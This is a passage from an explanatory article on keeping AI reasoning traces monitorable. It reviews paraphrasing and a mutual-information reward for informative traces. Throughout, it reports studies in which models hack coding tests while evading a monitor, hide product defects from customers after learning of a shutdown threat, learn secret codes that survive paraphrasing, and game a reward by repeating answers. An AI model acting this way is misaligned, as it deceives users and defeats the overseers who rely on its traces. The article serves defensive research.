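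A model trained with a paraphraser could learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which two models learned to communicate secretly despite a paraphraser meant to stop them. Developers could instead train without the paraphraser and add it at deployment. If accuracy then fell, that would suggest the model was using a code. They could also use very different paraphrasers for training and deployment.

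Paraphrasing requires extra computation for every trace and can damage good reasoning, as it seemed to when Anthropic interrupted a model to paraphrase its reasoning while it was still writing. Paraphrasing also doesn't address reasoning that the model leaves out of the trace.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues take a different approach and reward traces for being informative about what the model does next. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a trace Z and an output O on a given problem, it is

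I(O; Z) = Σ p(z, o) · log₂ [p(z, o) / (p(z) · p(o))]

where the sum covers every combination of trace and output. Suppose a model hacks the tests in half of its attempts, and half of its traces describe a hack:

| How the traces relate to the code | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| They match in every attempt | 1 bit |
| They match in 80% of attempts | 0.28 bits |
| They match in half of attempts | 0 bits |
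| They contradict each other in every attempt | 1 bit |

If the model hacked in every attempt, the information would also be zero, because there would be no uncertainty to reduce.

To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample n attempts at each problem x. For an attempt with trace z and output o, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the length of the output, π is the model's own probability and zₖ are the traces from all n attempts. An output that is likely after its own trace and unlikely after the others earns a high reward. For example, if two of four traces make the answer "yes" 90% likely and the other two make it 10% likely, the average is 50%. An attempt that answers "yes" after one of the first two traces earns ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces make "yes" 90% likely, it earns nothing.

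The method also caps the reward for the most informative traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest. This gave better monitorability than rewarding the average in every comparison the researchers made.

This method still puts pressure on the trace, but the reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model can't learn a particular monitor's blind spots. A model that states its plan to hack and then carries it out can score well, so training doesn't reward hiding the plan. The method also doesn't need examples labelled as good or bad behaviour.

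### Repairing three kinds of damage

Anwar and colleagues first used a length penalty to compress the traces of GPT-OSS-120B. They scored monitorability as the geometric mean of the same 0–4 ratings for legibility and coverage as before. On graduate-level science questions, compression lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for informative traces then recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. Compression had also lowered accuracy on the mathematics from 78% to 59%, and training for informative traces raised it to 64%.

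The loss was small to begin with, and the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. In a separate comparison, the repaired model scored 3.465 on the science questions, slightly below the compressed model's original score. The two sets of ratings presumably came from different grading runs.

The next model was the 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to hack while evading a monitor. The full method also limits how much training can change the output that follows a given trace:

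| Training | Attempts that hack | Attempts that solve the task | Hacks flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative traces alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, unflagged hacks fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%. Without the limit, unflagged hacks were even rarer, but about two-thirds of attempts neither hacked the tests nor solved the task.

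The reward doesn't favour honesty, so the drop in hacking needs another explanation. Anwar and colleagues suggest that it was easier for the model to pair an open trace with correct code than with a hack. A model that could hack openly just as easily might have kept hacking and only become more open about it, which would still help a monitor.

In the last case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on documents describing a monitor and a threat to shut the model down. No grader had penalised its traces. The model denied known defects in 55.6% of replies, often after reasoning that no public notice mentioned the fault, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After training with the full method, it denied defects in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials. The denial rate varied a lot between runs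 and had been as low as 14% earlier in training. The researchers couldn't produce the original concealment in two other open-weight models, so this result covers only one model.

### Effects on undamaged models

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, monitors predicted from part of a trace whether the response would be unsafe. After training, the stronger monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%, from 68% to 73%, and from 65% to 70%. The rate of unsafe responses fell on two benchmarks and changed little on the third.

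Answers may also have come to depend more on the traces. The researchers counted traces in which at least one stretch of reasoning clearly changed the probability of the eventual answer. For a 20-billion-parameter model judging ethical dilemmas, with a cue that favoured one answer, the share of such traces rose from 24% to 32%. The rise was smaller without the cue, and the uncertainty was large in both cases.

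Those traces also grew from an average of 35 sentences to 78. The researchers chose the version from step 50 after seeing that traces reached 135 sentences by step 100. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so length may account for part of the benefit. A developer that also wants to cut the cost of reasoning would be pushing traces to be both longer and shorter.

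The reward needs careful tuning too. In the earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues used a similar reward during reinforcement learning. When they made it too strong, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple traces and often failed even to produce a hack. Much weaker settings didn't reliably stop hacking.

### Whether an informative trace must be readable

A trace can be informative without being readable. Mutual information is just as high when every trace contradicts the code as when every trace matches it, and a trace in a private encoding can score as high as one in plain English. In the earlier equation experiment, the run with strongly encoded traces had by far the highest estimated information.

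Anwar and colleagues suggested calculating the reward from another model's probabilities, so that a model would get no reward for using a code only it understood. They didn't test this, and the reward would again depend on a particular reader, whose quirks the model could learn to exploit.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* relies instead on the limit in the full method, which applies to the change in outputs after each trace:

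χ² = Σₒ [π(o | x, z) − π_ref(o | x, z)]² / π_ref(o | x, z)

π_ref is the model before this training, and the experiments allow an average χ² between 0.2 and 1 for each output. Suppose the original model hacks 1% of the time after a trace that promises honest work. If training turned that promise into a secret signal that leads to a hack 99% of the time, χ² would be about 97, far over the limit.

Giving a meaning to nonsense is much cheaper. If the original model hacks half the time after a meaningless phrase, raising this to 99% gives a χ² of 0.96, and raising it to 82% gives only 0.4. The limit therefore protects the meanings of clear sentences much better than it prevents strange ones from acquiring a meaning. (This simplifies the outputs to two possibilities. In practice, any other change to the output also counts towards the limit.)

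The reward for information adjusts only the trace's tokens, and the limit adjusts only the output's, so nothing directly trains the model to read a new code. This is another safeguard, because a code earns no reward unless the model can both write and read it. But if the model can already read a code, neither safeguard applies, because using the code doesn't change how outputs follow from traces. The limit would even help preserve a code learned in earlier training, so developers should apply the method before traces become unreadable.

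The researchers checked what the coding model's traces meant after training by giving them to the original model. With these traces, the original model solved 47.6% of tasks, compared with 48.2% for the trained model and 12% for the original model using its own traces. If the trained model had relied on a private code, the original model should have done much worse. But the models trained without the limit showed no sign of a code either, so the experiment doesn't show that the limit prevented one. The method is also untested as a cure for encoded reasoning, because none of the three damaged models had reasoned in a code.

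A model might also make its trace informative by repeating the answer. When the researchers in the earlier paper told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of them, and the estimated information rose only modestly. But a trace can repeat its answer without explaining it, so developers would need to check for this separately.

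### Comparing the options

| Option | Pressure it relieves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding traces from graders | Penalties on what the trace admits | Checking every grader and giving up a training signal | Mentions of hacking held steady in Google's run without access to the trace |
| Rewarding one language | Drift between languages | Slightly worse performance | DeepSeek used it for R1, but it doesn't test meaning |
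| Separating reasoner and writer | Spillover, and new codes if the reader is frozen | Extra models, one of which may stop improving | Mixed results on spillover in a small model |
| Paraphrasing during training | Drift and codes that depend on wording | Extra computation and damaged reasoning | Strong against codes built by researchers, weaker against models trained to evade it |
| Rewarding informative traces | Omission and misleading traces | Longer traces and careful tuning | Improvements in three damaged models and several undamaged ones |

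Hiding traces from graders seems worth doing whichever view of drift is right, because it removes a known incentive to conceal reasoning and has little downside. Rewarding informative traces has the best evidence of repairing damage, but Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether the improvement lasts through further training, including renewed pressure to evade a monitor. Paraphrasing traces could complement this reward, since a coded trace can still be informative, but the code may not survive rewording.

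None of these options stops a model from doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training models to end some forward passes early, which would leave less room for hidden computation when the next token is easy to predict. The model should then put more of its reasoning in the trace, but developers would have to pay to generate the longer traces.
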